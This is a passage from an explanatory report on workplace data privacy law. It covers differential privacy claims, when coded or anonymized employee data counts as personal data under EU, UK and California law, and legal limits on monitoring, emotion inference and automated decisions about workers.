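The U.S. Census Bureau's *Technical Appendices for Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes* explain how it uses official records to count the graduates of each college and field of study who go into each industry and state. The Bureau adds a whole-number version of Laplace noise to these counts, with an ε of 1.5. According to Ted, the earnings figures use another 1.5, for a total of 3. Many of the real counts are zero, so the noise makes some of them negative. The Bureau sets the negative counts to zero, then randomly subtracts people from other cells, mainly the less plausible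 ones, to keep the totals unchanged. For earnings, it also applies a minimum group size, withholding any cell with a noisy count below 30.

### Judging a vendor's claim

Microsoft says on its Viva Insights privacy page that differential privacy makes it "impossible to discern the individual activities or metrics" of anyone on a manager's team, a much stronger claim than the labor statistics would support. Differential privacy by definition limits how much a result can change an observer's belief, but a high ε allows the observer to become nearly certain, so the definition doesn't justify the word "impossible".

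Neither the privacy page nor Microsoft's technical documentation gives ε or the unit of privacy. According to a notice on the documentation, it covers the older Workplace Analytics app, not the current platform. It describes the method as introducing "slight variations" to the data. Without the parameters, nobody outside the company can tell how strong the protection is or whether it still works as described.

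A simple calculation gives some reason for doubt. Suppose a manager sees the average number of evening hours a team of eight worked each week, and the product counts at most 20 hours per person. One employee can change the average by up to 2.5 hours. At ε = 1, the noise added each week would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 hours, which any manager would notice. If the figures are only slightly altered, ε must be high, the product must count far fewer hours per person, or the unit of protection must be smaller than an employee's week. Any of these might be reasonable, but a customer would need to know which Microsoft had chosen.

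NIST finalized *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In its announcement, NIST used a vendor's guarantee that re-identification will be impossible as an example of a claim that needs careful evaluation. The 2023 draft arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top, the unit of privacy below it, then the algorithms, and raw data access and data collection near the bottom. Each part depends on those beneath it, so a buyer can't evaluate a guarantee from ε alone.

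*Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the privacy software vendor Captain Compliance, indicates that the final version kept the main advice. It describes protecting everything about a user as the safest default, and warns that an ε above 10 may not give meaningful protection, especially to people with unusual data, who in an office could include the only person who works nights.

*Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that industry uses a wider range of ε than academic research and doesn't disclose its settings adequately. Howarth, Altman and colleagues propose a public register of such settings in *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). A version is already online, and Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports that many practitioners in a Harvard user study thought it could become a hub for developing good practice.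 A register would make it easier for buyers to compare vendors' claims, but someone would still have to check that the software matched its entry.

### What the noise doesn't hide

Differential privacy doesn't prevent conclusions about a whole group. If 360 of the 400 people in customer support report exhaustion, noise that shifts the count by one or two makes no difference, and a manager can conclude that any given member is probably exhausted. The definition permits this because the manager would have reached the same conclusion without that person's answer. NIST likewise says in its draft that differential privacy doesn't stop people from making inferences about someone.

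Correlated records are a bigger problem for differential privacy at work than among strangers, because colleagues share routines. If Joan and five teammates always stay late together, the teammates' records reveal that she stayed late even if hers are left out. Noise designed to protect one person at ε = 1 protects the six together only at ε = 6. A guarantee for individuals also doesn't necessarily protect a secret merger that shows up in many employees' calendars and travel.

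The guarantee also covers only the results the company applied it to. If the company publishes a noisy count of late workers and an exact average of the same team's hours, the noise in the count doesn't protect the average. Adding noise to the team figures a manager sees wouldn't protect the coded rows that Microsoft's Viva Insights gives analysts. It also wouldn't affect what a colleague already knows or can find in old emails.

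As with redaction, central noise doesn't stop the employer from looking Joan up in the original records. NIST warns in its draft that a breach of those records completely nullifies the protection. Whether the noisy results are legally anonymous is a separate question from whether the original records are.

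## When the law treats anonymized workplace data as personal

Most privacy law covers only personal data, so a company that wants to use Joan Birtles's coded file must first establish whether the file is personal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must have a legal basis for using personal data, tell people what it does with the data, and let them see their own records. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so it wouldn't stop the company from keeping an anonymous file forever, selling it, or training a model on it without telling anyone.

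Six Uber drivers used their GDPR right to see their records because they wanted to know how the company's systems matched them with passengers and set prices. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified personal data and information about some automated decisions, as Turki reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). The drivers would not have had this right if the records had been anonymous.

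The GDPR applies when a company anonymizes data, because the company starts with personal data. According to the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymization, the company needs a legal basis for that step too, and shouldn't call the result "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

### Personal and pseudonymized data in the EU

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. Data that fall outside this definition are anonymous. Data in which codes replace names count as pseudonymized only if the company keeps the key, and anything else that could link the codes to people, separate and protected. Replacing Joan's name with E-4471 and leaving the key in the same folder wouldn't qualify.

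Information can relate to a person even if it is mainly about something else. The EDPB gives the example of a taxi company that collects its cars' locations to plan better routes. The data also show when each driver takes a break, so they relate to the drivers. A log of when a meeting room is occupied could relate to Joan in the same way if her manager could use it to check on her.

The EDPB takes identifying someone to mean distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. An advertising company that uses a code to track a visitor across several websites and choose adverts for them has identified that visitor, even if it never learns who they are. A program that gave E-4471 fewer tasks because of her activity log would also have identified her.

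EU law counts only "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The Court of Justice has explained this phrase mainly by excluding methods whose chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice because they are illegal, impossible, or take disproportionate time, cost and labor.

The EDPB applies these exclusions cautiously. A contractual ban on identifying people doesn't count as a legal ban, so a vendor's promise not to identify anyone can support technical protections but can't replace them. Even a legal ban may not be enough if there is evidence that people break it. The EDPB also advises against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, since motives are hard to assess and can change. For example, a manager who didn't care who wrote a survey comment may want to know after a complaint.

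### The three criteria

In 2014 the EU's privacy regulators proposed three tests for anonymity, usually called singling out, linkability and inference. The EDPB's 2026 draft updates them:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to deduce something about a particular person that could affect them and that they couldn't have deduced from general knowledge.

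Joan's file fails all three tests. Her combination of office, program and hours is unique, the meetings in her file also appear in the company's calendars, and her visits to the HR portal support a guess about her plans that general knowledge of payroll staff would not.

Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further. For example, a record of someone's answers to 30 opinion questions may be unique, but nobody can link it to a person if it contains no demographic details and the answers exist nowhere else.

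A company can apply the tests by assessing what each likely reader knows and could find out, or by assuming that any existing method of identifying people is available to somebody. With the second approach, it may treat some anonymous data as personal, but this approach suits an employer that can't know what colleagues have noticed about one another. Either way, the whole file counts as personal data if one person in it remains identifiable, unless the company handles that person's record separately.

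The public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

### EDPS v SRB

The leading ruling on whether data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017, the SRB had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB invited their comments and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names.

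Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, agreed. The SRB challenged the EDPS's decision in the EU's General Court, which annulled it in 2023.

On September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice set aside that judgment. As Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarizes, the Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that the SRB's duty to name recipients depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the authors when it collected the data. It could, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. But the Court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal for everyone who holds them. Whether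 they are personal for a recipient depends on what that recipient could do to identify people.

The case arose under the regulation that covers EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does. An employer that promises confidentiality and then sends coded survey comments to a consultancy is in much the same position as the SRB.

The ruling complicated the EDPB's guidance on pseudonymization. The EDPB adopted a draft in January 2025, according to *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025). That draft treated coded data as personal even when one party held the data and another held the key, which is too broad after the ruling. The EDPB was still working on the final version in early 2026. The draft's practical advice remains useful. In it, the EDPB advises a company to decide who should be unable to identify people from the coded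 data, such as its analysts, and then to keep the key and other revealing information away from them.

### A coded log sent to a vendor

Suppose Joan's employer sends coded activity logs to a software vendor but keeps the key. The vendor's legal position depends on what it does with the logs.

| Holder | If the vendor can't identify anyone | If a language model could do so cheaply |
|---|---|---|
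| Employer with the key | Personal | Personal |
| Vendor making reports on the employer's instructions | Personal | Personal |
| Vendor using the logs for its own research | Anonymous for the vendor | Personal |

Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data, and a vendor that follows the employer's instructions is a processor. The EDPB says a processor should treat data as personal if they are personal for the controller. Otherwise, an employer could remove legal protections from its staff's records by paying someone else to analyze them. In most purchases of workplace analytics, the vendor is probably a processor, so it can't avoid the GDPR simply by not having the key.

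The logs could be anonymous in the hands of a vendor that uses them for its own research. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that shares coded patient records with an independent institute, which decides for itself how to study them. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients. The employer would still need a legal basis for sharing the logs and would have to tell Joan who received them.

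A monitoring vendor may find it hard to show that it can't identify anyone. If employees sign in to its product with their work email addresses, it may already have a list of names to match with the logs. According to the EDPB, if a vendor is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who could identify people, the data become personal for the vendor as well.

Suppose the logs include document titles, and the vendor could have an AI agent search the web to try to identify each employee, at a cost of a few dollars per person, as researchers have done with forum users. If the agent could name people with enough confidence, the logs would be personal data for the vendor even if it never ran the search, because the legal test is what the vendor is reasonably likely to be able to do. The vendor would need its own legal basis for processing the logs and would have duties to the employees. The employer's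 duties would hardly change, since it was sharing personal data all along.

The agent wouldn't have to identify many people. If it confidently named 50 of 1,000 employees and was right about 45, the whole file would be personal under the EDPB's draft, unless the vendor separated those records. If it instead guessed a name for all 1,000 and got 45 right, but nobody could tell which, that would probably not be enough, as in the EDPB's example of the inferred salaries.

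### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have amended the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information isn't personal for a holder who can't identify the person by means the holder is reasonably likely to use. Much of this resembles the SRB ruling, but under the proposal data also would not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify people. A vendor that couldn't identify Joan could therefore treat her log as anonymous even if it planned to sell the log to a company that could identify her.

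A second provision would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymization takes data outside the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) defends giving the Commission this power, arguing that the body that enforces the law shouldn't be the only one to define its scope. The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, also urged the EU to keep both changes, saying in a letter that dropping them would undermine some of the package's most important simplifications.

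The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they argued a definition should state what personal data are, not what they aren't, and that the Commission shouldn't decide what falls outside the law. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

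The Council, which represents the member states, sided with the regulators. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed on October 21, 2026, on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymization. An earlier draft (Council of the EU, 2026) included a paragraph on passing coded data to someone who could identify the people in them. The Commission's wording would have helped companies most in that situation.

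The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and can negotiate with the Council only after that. As of December 2026, the old definition and the Court's reading of it therefore still apply.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. Its regulator, the ICO, suggests testing anonymity by asking whether a "motivated intruder", meaning a reasonably competent outsider, could identify someone from the data. The ICO doesn't assume that the intruder can hack computers or will commit burglary, whereas the EDPB sometimes expects companies to consider criminals and foreign intelligence agencies.

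An employer could run the test by giving a coded file to someone outside the project and asking them to name as many people as they can. If the data will stay inside the company, the tester should also have the information a colleague would have. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organization that de-identified them. There are defenses, including one for people testing the protection. The law might deter Joan's curious colleague, but only if he knew about it and thought someone would find out.

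The United States has no general federal privacy law, and most states' general privacy laws exclude employees. California's law has covered employees since 2023 if their employer is large enough or handles enough personal data. The law exempts "deidentified" information, which a business can't reasonably use to infer information about a particular person or link to them. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the information from being associated with anyone, promise publicly not to re-identify it, and require recipients by contract to follow the same rules. The business may try to re-identify people only to check whether its deidentification works.

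California therefore gives promises a formal role that they lack in the EDPB's guidance, but a promise isn't enough by itself. An employer that regularly uses its key to look up employees couldn't call their coded records deidentified, even if it had publicly promised not to reidentify them. A recipient that kept its promise could still lose the exemption if language models made the records reasonably easy to link to people.

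### When an inference is personal data

In EU law, an inference about an identifiable person is usually personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, because the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. An estimate that an identifiable employee has an 80% chance of resigning is therefore her personal data, even if she has no plans to leave.

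In an earlier case, *YS* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in a file on a residence permit application wasn't itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. By analogy, an employer could argue that its general theory of why people resign isn't personal data, but the argument would be much weaker for a score next to an employee's name.

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including those that reveal health, religion, sexual orientation or trade union membership. A company may use them only if an exception applies. Three rulings extended this protection to facts that someone could infer:

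| Ruling | Data | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| *OT* (2022) | The name of an official's partner, published online | Sexual orientation |
| *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) | Visits to websites and apps on sensitive subjects | Any of the protected facts |
| *Lindenapotheke* (2024) | Online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies | Health |

In the Meta case, the Court said it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company meant to obtain it. In the pharmacy case, orders counted as health data even though customers might have been buying medicine for someone else.

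On this reasoning, Joan's 50 minutes in the parental leave section could be health data, although payroll staff read such pages for work. The Court hasn't ruled on a case like hers. If it applied the same reasoning there, ordinary office logs would contain a lot of health data that employers would find hard to separate. The Meta ruling also requires a company to treat a whole dataset as sensitive if it can't process the sensitive parts separately.

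The ICO takes a narrower view, treating an inferred trait as sensitive only if the inference is reasonably certain or if an organization uses even a guess to treat someone differently. So a log of Joan's page visits might not be sensitive until her employer used it to look for pregnant staff.

California's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behavior or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see the inferences a business has made about them, even those drawn from public information. People can limit a business's use of sensitive data, such as union membership or health, only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them.

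### Whether cheap identification makes anonymity unsafe

In Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026), Jacqueline Klosek of the law firm Goodwin and two colleagues argue that companies can no longer rely on anonymity as a legal category. Many businesses treat data as permanently safe once they have removed names and other direct identifiers, but AI now makes it faster and cheaper to match what remains with public profiles or leaked data. A file that was anonymous when a company sold it may become personal later, which could affect products and contracts built on it. The EDPB partly agrees. It expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identification further, and recommends that companies periodically reassess data they consider anonymous.

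The legal test has arguably always depended on context and on how hard it is to identify someone. Under the GDPR's preamble, adopted in 2016, companies should consider the time and money needed for identification, the technology available and how it is likely to develop. In the same year, the Court of Justice ruled in *Breyer* that an IP address was personal data for a website operator that had legal means of finding out who was using it. As identification gets easier, many anonymized files become personal data under the same test. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) presents the SRB ruling as a continuation of this approach.

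The reply works well for the GDPR but less well for rules based on checklists. For example, one method in the US health privacy rules lets an organization de-identify medical records by deleting 18 types of identifier, provided it doesn't actually know that the remaining information could be used to identify a patient. A language model could make patients in such records much easier to identify without changing the records' legal status.

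Even the GDPR's flexible test doesn't help with data that have already left the company. Joan's employer can reclassify, restrict or delete a file on its own server, but not copies that strangers have downloaded, like those of the Australian staff survey. The case for treating anonymity as temporary is therefore strongest for published data. Treating it as temporary matters less for files that stay with the employer, which are usually personal data anyway because the employer has the key or the original records.

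Lawmakers can also write rules that don't depend on anonymity. Klosek and her colleagues cite the US Justice Department's 2025 Data Security Program, which restricts transfers of large amounts of sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia. It generally covers even anonymized data if they concern enough people or devices. For precise location data, the threshold is more than 1,000 US devices, so a company that tracks a few thousand work phones could exceed it even if it records no names.

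## Legal limits on monitoring and inference at work

Even if the law treats Joan Birtles's coded records as personal data, her employer may analyze them, but it must follow rules on what it may collect and infer, how it may use the results in decisions, and what it may keep secret. Under the EU's GDPR, which the UK has kept in amended form, an employer must be able to justify monitoring before it begins. But in the United States, an employer may generally monitor its own accounts and devices unless a specific law forbids it.

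### Collection in Europe

EU regulators advise employers not to rely on consent for most data about staff, because consent counts under the GDPR only if people give it freely, and employees can't easily refuse the company that pays them. The regulators accept consent when refusing has no adverse consequences. In one of their examples, a film crew shoots in part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. Few employers offer an equivalent job without monitoring. Employees can also withdraw their consent at any time, and the company would then have to stop recording them.

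Most private employers rely on their "legitimate interests" to justify monitoring. The monitoring must be necessary for a lawful purpose, and employees' interests must not outweigh the employer's. Monitoring isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work. A company looking for overloaded teams could use weekly totals, so it would struggle to justify logging everyone's keystrokes. If someone stole a customer list, the company could probably justify examining the file access records of the people who could open it.

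Before starting any monitoring likely to put people at high risk, an employer must write a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the monitoring, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to employees and how the company will reduce them. EU regulators list nine warning signs and usually consider two enough to require an assessment. The signs include systematic monitoring and monitoring of people who can't easily object, which is often true of employees. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before it starts monitoring. But the employer writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it, so employees may never learn what it concluded.

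The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the UK and every EU country, considered a case of an employer reading an employee's messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him. Romania's courts upheld the dismissal.

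In Bărbulescu v. Romania, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee's private life and correspondence. They hadn't established whether the employer had warned him that it might read his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The Court held that an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to zero. It also distinguished between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content, which requires stronger justification. That distinction makes collecting metadata easier to justify, although metadata alone can reveal an employee's friendships and routines.

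The best-known case on detailed productivity records concerns Amazon's French warehouses, where each worker carries a scanner. Amazon used every scan to calculate measures of quality, productivity and inactivity. In December 2023 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, according to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on December 23, 2025, the trade publication PPC Land reports.

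| What Amazon did | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an item that a worker scanned within 1.25 seconds of the last one | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Recorded scanner inactivity of more than ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Recorded shorter interruptions | Unlawful | Lawful, around scheduled breaks |
| Kept all the indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every pause. The court found that the 1.25-second rule helped Amazon catch storage errors without setting a work pace, and that the ten-minute threshold was long enough to exclude ordinary short pauses. The CNIL said the third indicator covered any interruption of one to ten minutes, while the court said it covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. The ruling therefore doesn't clearly allow an employer to log every short pause.

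Amazon lost on how long it kept the data. The CNIL had argued that supervisors could use live data to help or reassign workers and weekly totals to appraise and train them. The court agreed that Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. The ruling suggests that office employers could more easily defend a live measure with a narrow purpose than an archive of the same measure. An archive also makes it easier to recognize employees from their habits.

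In October 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on monitoring workers. It advises employers to explain what they monitor and why, to choose the least intrusive method, and to seek workers' views unless they have a good reason not to. The ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances and notes that people expect more privacy at home than in the office. The guidance isn't law, but it explains data protection law, which the ICO enforces. In February 2024, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, partly because they had not offered employees a clear alternative.

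Employee representatives can sometimes prevent monitoring before it starts. In Germany, if employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose, so it can cover ordinary office software.

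French law requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult a similar committee first. The committee can't veto the plan, but courts can enforce the consultation. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had begun to pilot before its committee had finished considering them. Neither country's rule helps employees without such a body.

### Collection in the United States

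The main federal statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, bans intercepting calls and electronic messages and opening stored messages without authorization. Three exceptions cover most of what employers do:

- **Consent:** One party to a conversation can agree to its interception, so employers ask staff to accept a monitoring policy.
- **Ordinary business use:** An employer can listen to calls on business equipment for business reasons. Under an earlier version of the law, a federal appeals court held in *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983) that an employer must stop listening once it is clear that a call is personal.
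- **Provision of the service:** A company that provides an email service can open the messages stored on it. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), another appeals court applied this to a company that had searched an agent's email on its own server.

Consent is therefore one of the strongest justifications for monitoring in the United States but one of the weakest in Europe. The US ban on interception applies to the contents of messages, so it mostly doesn't cover logs of who wrote to whom. Private accounts have more protection. In 2008 a federal court in New York held that a fitness company had broken the law by opening a former employee's personal email with a password saved on its computer.

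The federal statute does little to restrain an employer that monitors its own systems under a policy its staff have accepted, and it dates from long before a language model could read every message in a company. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center overstated the case when she told the journalist Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that "there are literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management.

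### Inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines limit the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and the way someone types. Under this reading, the ban covers software that infers from an employee's typing rhythm that she is angry, but not software that infers it from the words of her messages. The GDPR would still apply to the analysis of her messages.

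The Act doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a system may warn a driver who is falling asleep. The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. An employer can't use it to justify general monitoring for stress or burnout, even if the aim is to help employees.

California's new ban covers text as well. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. An employer may not use an AI surveillance tool to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from measurements of the nervous system. The law does not limit the ban to predictions from biometric data, although an Associated Press story, ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), describes it that way. The law defines a surveillance tool as almost any system that collects employees' data, communications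 or behavior. The ban therefore appears to cover a program that searched Joan's chat for signs of frustration.

The law doesn't specify a start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026. It explicitly doesn't prevent employers from using surveillance tools to ensure safety. Employers and regulators may disagree about what counts as ensuring safety, because a company could describe a search for stressed employees as a safety measure.

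### Inferring union activity and other sensitive facts

The EU's Platform Work Directive contains the most specific bans on inference about workers. It covers people who work through digital labor platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers, including those who are self-employed. A platform may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
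- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives;
- collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work;
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively;
- infer ethnicity, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation.

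These rules go further than the AI Act. They cover psychological states inferred from text, and they ban predicting union activity even if the platform never acts on the prediction. But they don't cover Joan, because her employer is an ordinary company. A payroll clerk has none of these specific protections, even if the clerk's employer uses the same software as a delivery platform.

The EU Platform Work Directive aims to protect more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on its implementation in Germany. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law (Ius Laboris, a law firm network, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026), and some were far behind. Germany had published no draft law by September 28, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU agency for living and working conditions. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states,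 had asked the government for a bill on September 25. Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*.

The delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country passes its own law. A German courier can already complain that a private platform has broken the GDPR, but generally can't yet sue it for breaking the directive's more specific bans.

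In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. It bars employers from spying on this activity or giving employees the impression that they are doing so. The Act does not cover supervisors, farm workers, independent contractors or public employees.

How the Act applies to predictions is less clear. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes software from Perceptyx that uses staff surveys and HR data to predict "vulnerability to union organizing". The software can flag groups or locations, as well as the risk that employees will leave. Removing names wouldn't prevent this, since an employer could respond to a high score for its Leeds office without knowing who supported a union. Employees who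 answered a survey about their workload might not consider the survey spying, and they may never find out how the company used their answers.

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed a stricter approach. She asked the Board to presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. Under her proposal, employers could defend themselves by showing a legitimate need that outweighed employees' rights, and would usually have to disclose the technology they used.

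William Cowen, the acting general counsel under President Trump, withdrew her memo on February 14, 2025. The Board had never adopted the proposal, and for most of 2025 it had too few members to decide cases. The withdrawal made the agency's lawyers less likely to challenge monitoring systems, but it did not change the statute, so an employer that tracks known organizers can still break the law.

The June 2026 version of California's Senate Bill 947 would have barred employers from basing decisions about pay, promotion, discipline and other terms of employment on a system that predicts a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions." This would have included systems that predict resignations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), does not include the ban.

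The final law forbids employers to use automated systems to infer protected characteristics, such as religion, disability or sexual orientation. It also bans systems that "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. The committee's analysis of the June version has "or" instead of "and". Because of the change, an employer might argue that the law allows it to predict who will organize as long as it doesn't punish them.

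An earlier version of another bill, AB 1883, would similarly have banned surveillance tools that infer whether workers are engaging in protected activity, according to the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That provision was removed, leaving only the bans on inferring emotions and collecting neural data.

### Decisions based on a score

The GDPR allows employers to fully automate decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal, only in limited circumstances. Employers usually have to let the employee challenge the decision before a person. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's resignation score could count as one if managers nearly always followed it. The CNIL fined Uber nearly €825 million over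 automated decisions, according to its *Décisions automatisées*.

The AI Act will add duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, the Act treats AI as high-risk when employers use it for recruitment, promotion, termination, task allocation or performance monitoring. The supplier must test such a system, document it and declare its accuracy. The employer must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Suppliers can be exempt from these duties if the system performs only a minor supporting task and does not profile people.

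These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published a regulation postponing them on July 24, and it took effect on July 27. The new date for employment systems is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market by the starting date unless their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older product for years without these duties.

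Senate Bill 947 is California's main law on automated decisions about workers, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use a result that the person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

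The human check may be weaker than it sounds, because the final law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. The June version required an independent investigation. If a program flagged Joan for leaving early on Tuesdays, a reviewer could open the badge log, see that she left at 15:00 and confirm the result without asking why. That would be unfair if she had agreed those hours with her manager, even though the data was correct.

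The law also covers only discipline and termination. The committee describes a company whose cameras wrongly penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, costing some drivers a bonus. The law doesn't define "discipline," so a lost bonus might not count. The law also excludes independent contractors, whom the June version had included, and a union contract can waive the law's rules if the contract offers its own protection.

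Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which might not deter a large company that dismisses few people this way. State officials can also sue for damages and court orders.

Separate rules under California's privacy law take effect on January 1, 2027, and cover more kinds of decisions, including promotion, pay and work assignments. Businesses that use technology to replace human judgment in these decisions will have to tell employees beforehand, explain the technology on request, and in some cases let them opt out. A company can avoid the rules by leaving the decision to a person who understands the system's output and has the authority to change the decision.

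### Secrecy

An employee can use few of these rights if she doesn't know she is being monitored. Under the GDPR, Joan's employer must give her a notice stating why it collects her data, how long it keeps them and who receives them. Her right to see her records also covers any score about her. According to the Amazon decision, until April 2020 the company had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. Amazon didn't contest that finding on appeal.

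No general federal law requires private employers in the United States to announce monitoring. Since May 2022, New York has required employers to give new staff written notice that their email, calls and internet use may be monitored, get them to acknowledge the notice, and post it where employees can see it. The penalty is $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

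A New York notice can be very general. An employer could tell Joan that it "may monitor all electronic communications" without mentioning that a model uses them to predict whether she will resign. Once she acknowledged the notice, the employer could also cite it as evidence that she consented under the federal statute, so a law meant to end secret monitoring can make the monitoring easier to defend.

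In most other states, employees have to guess what their employers collect and how they use it. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Associated Press that people using an employer's machine "should expect that there's some type of monitoring" (ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026)). Employees can sensibly follow this advice and still not know which records affect which decisions. At Meta, for example, staff knew that a tool recorded their screens but had to analyze its log files to find out what else it might be collecting.

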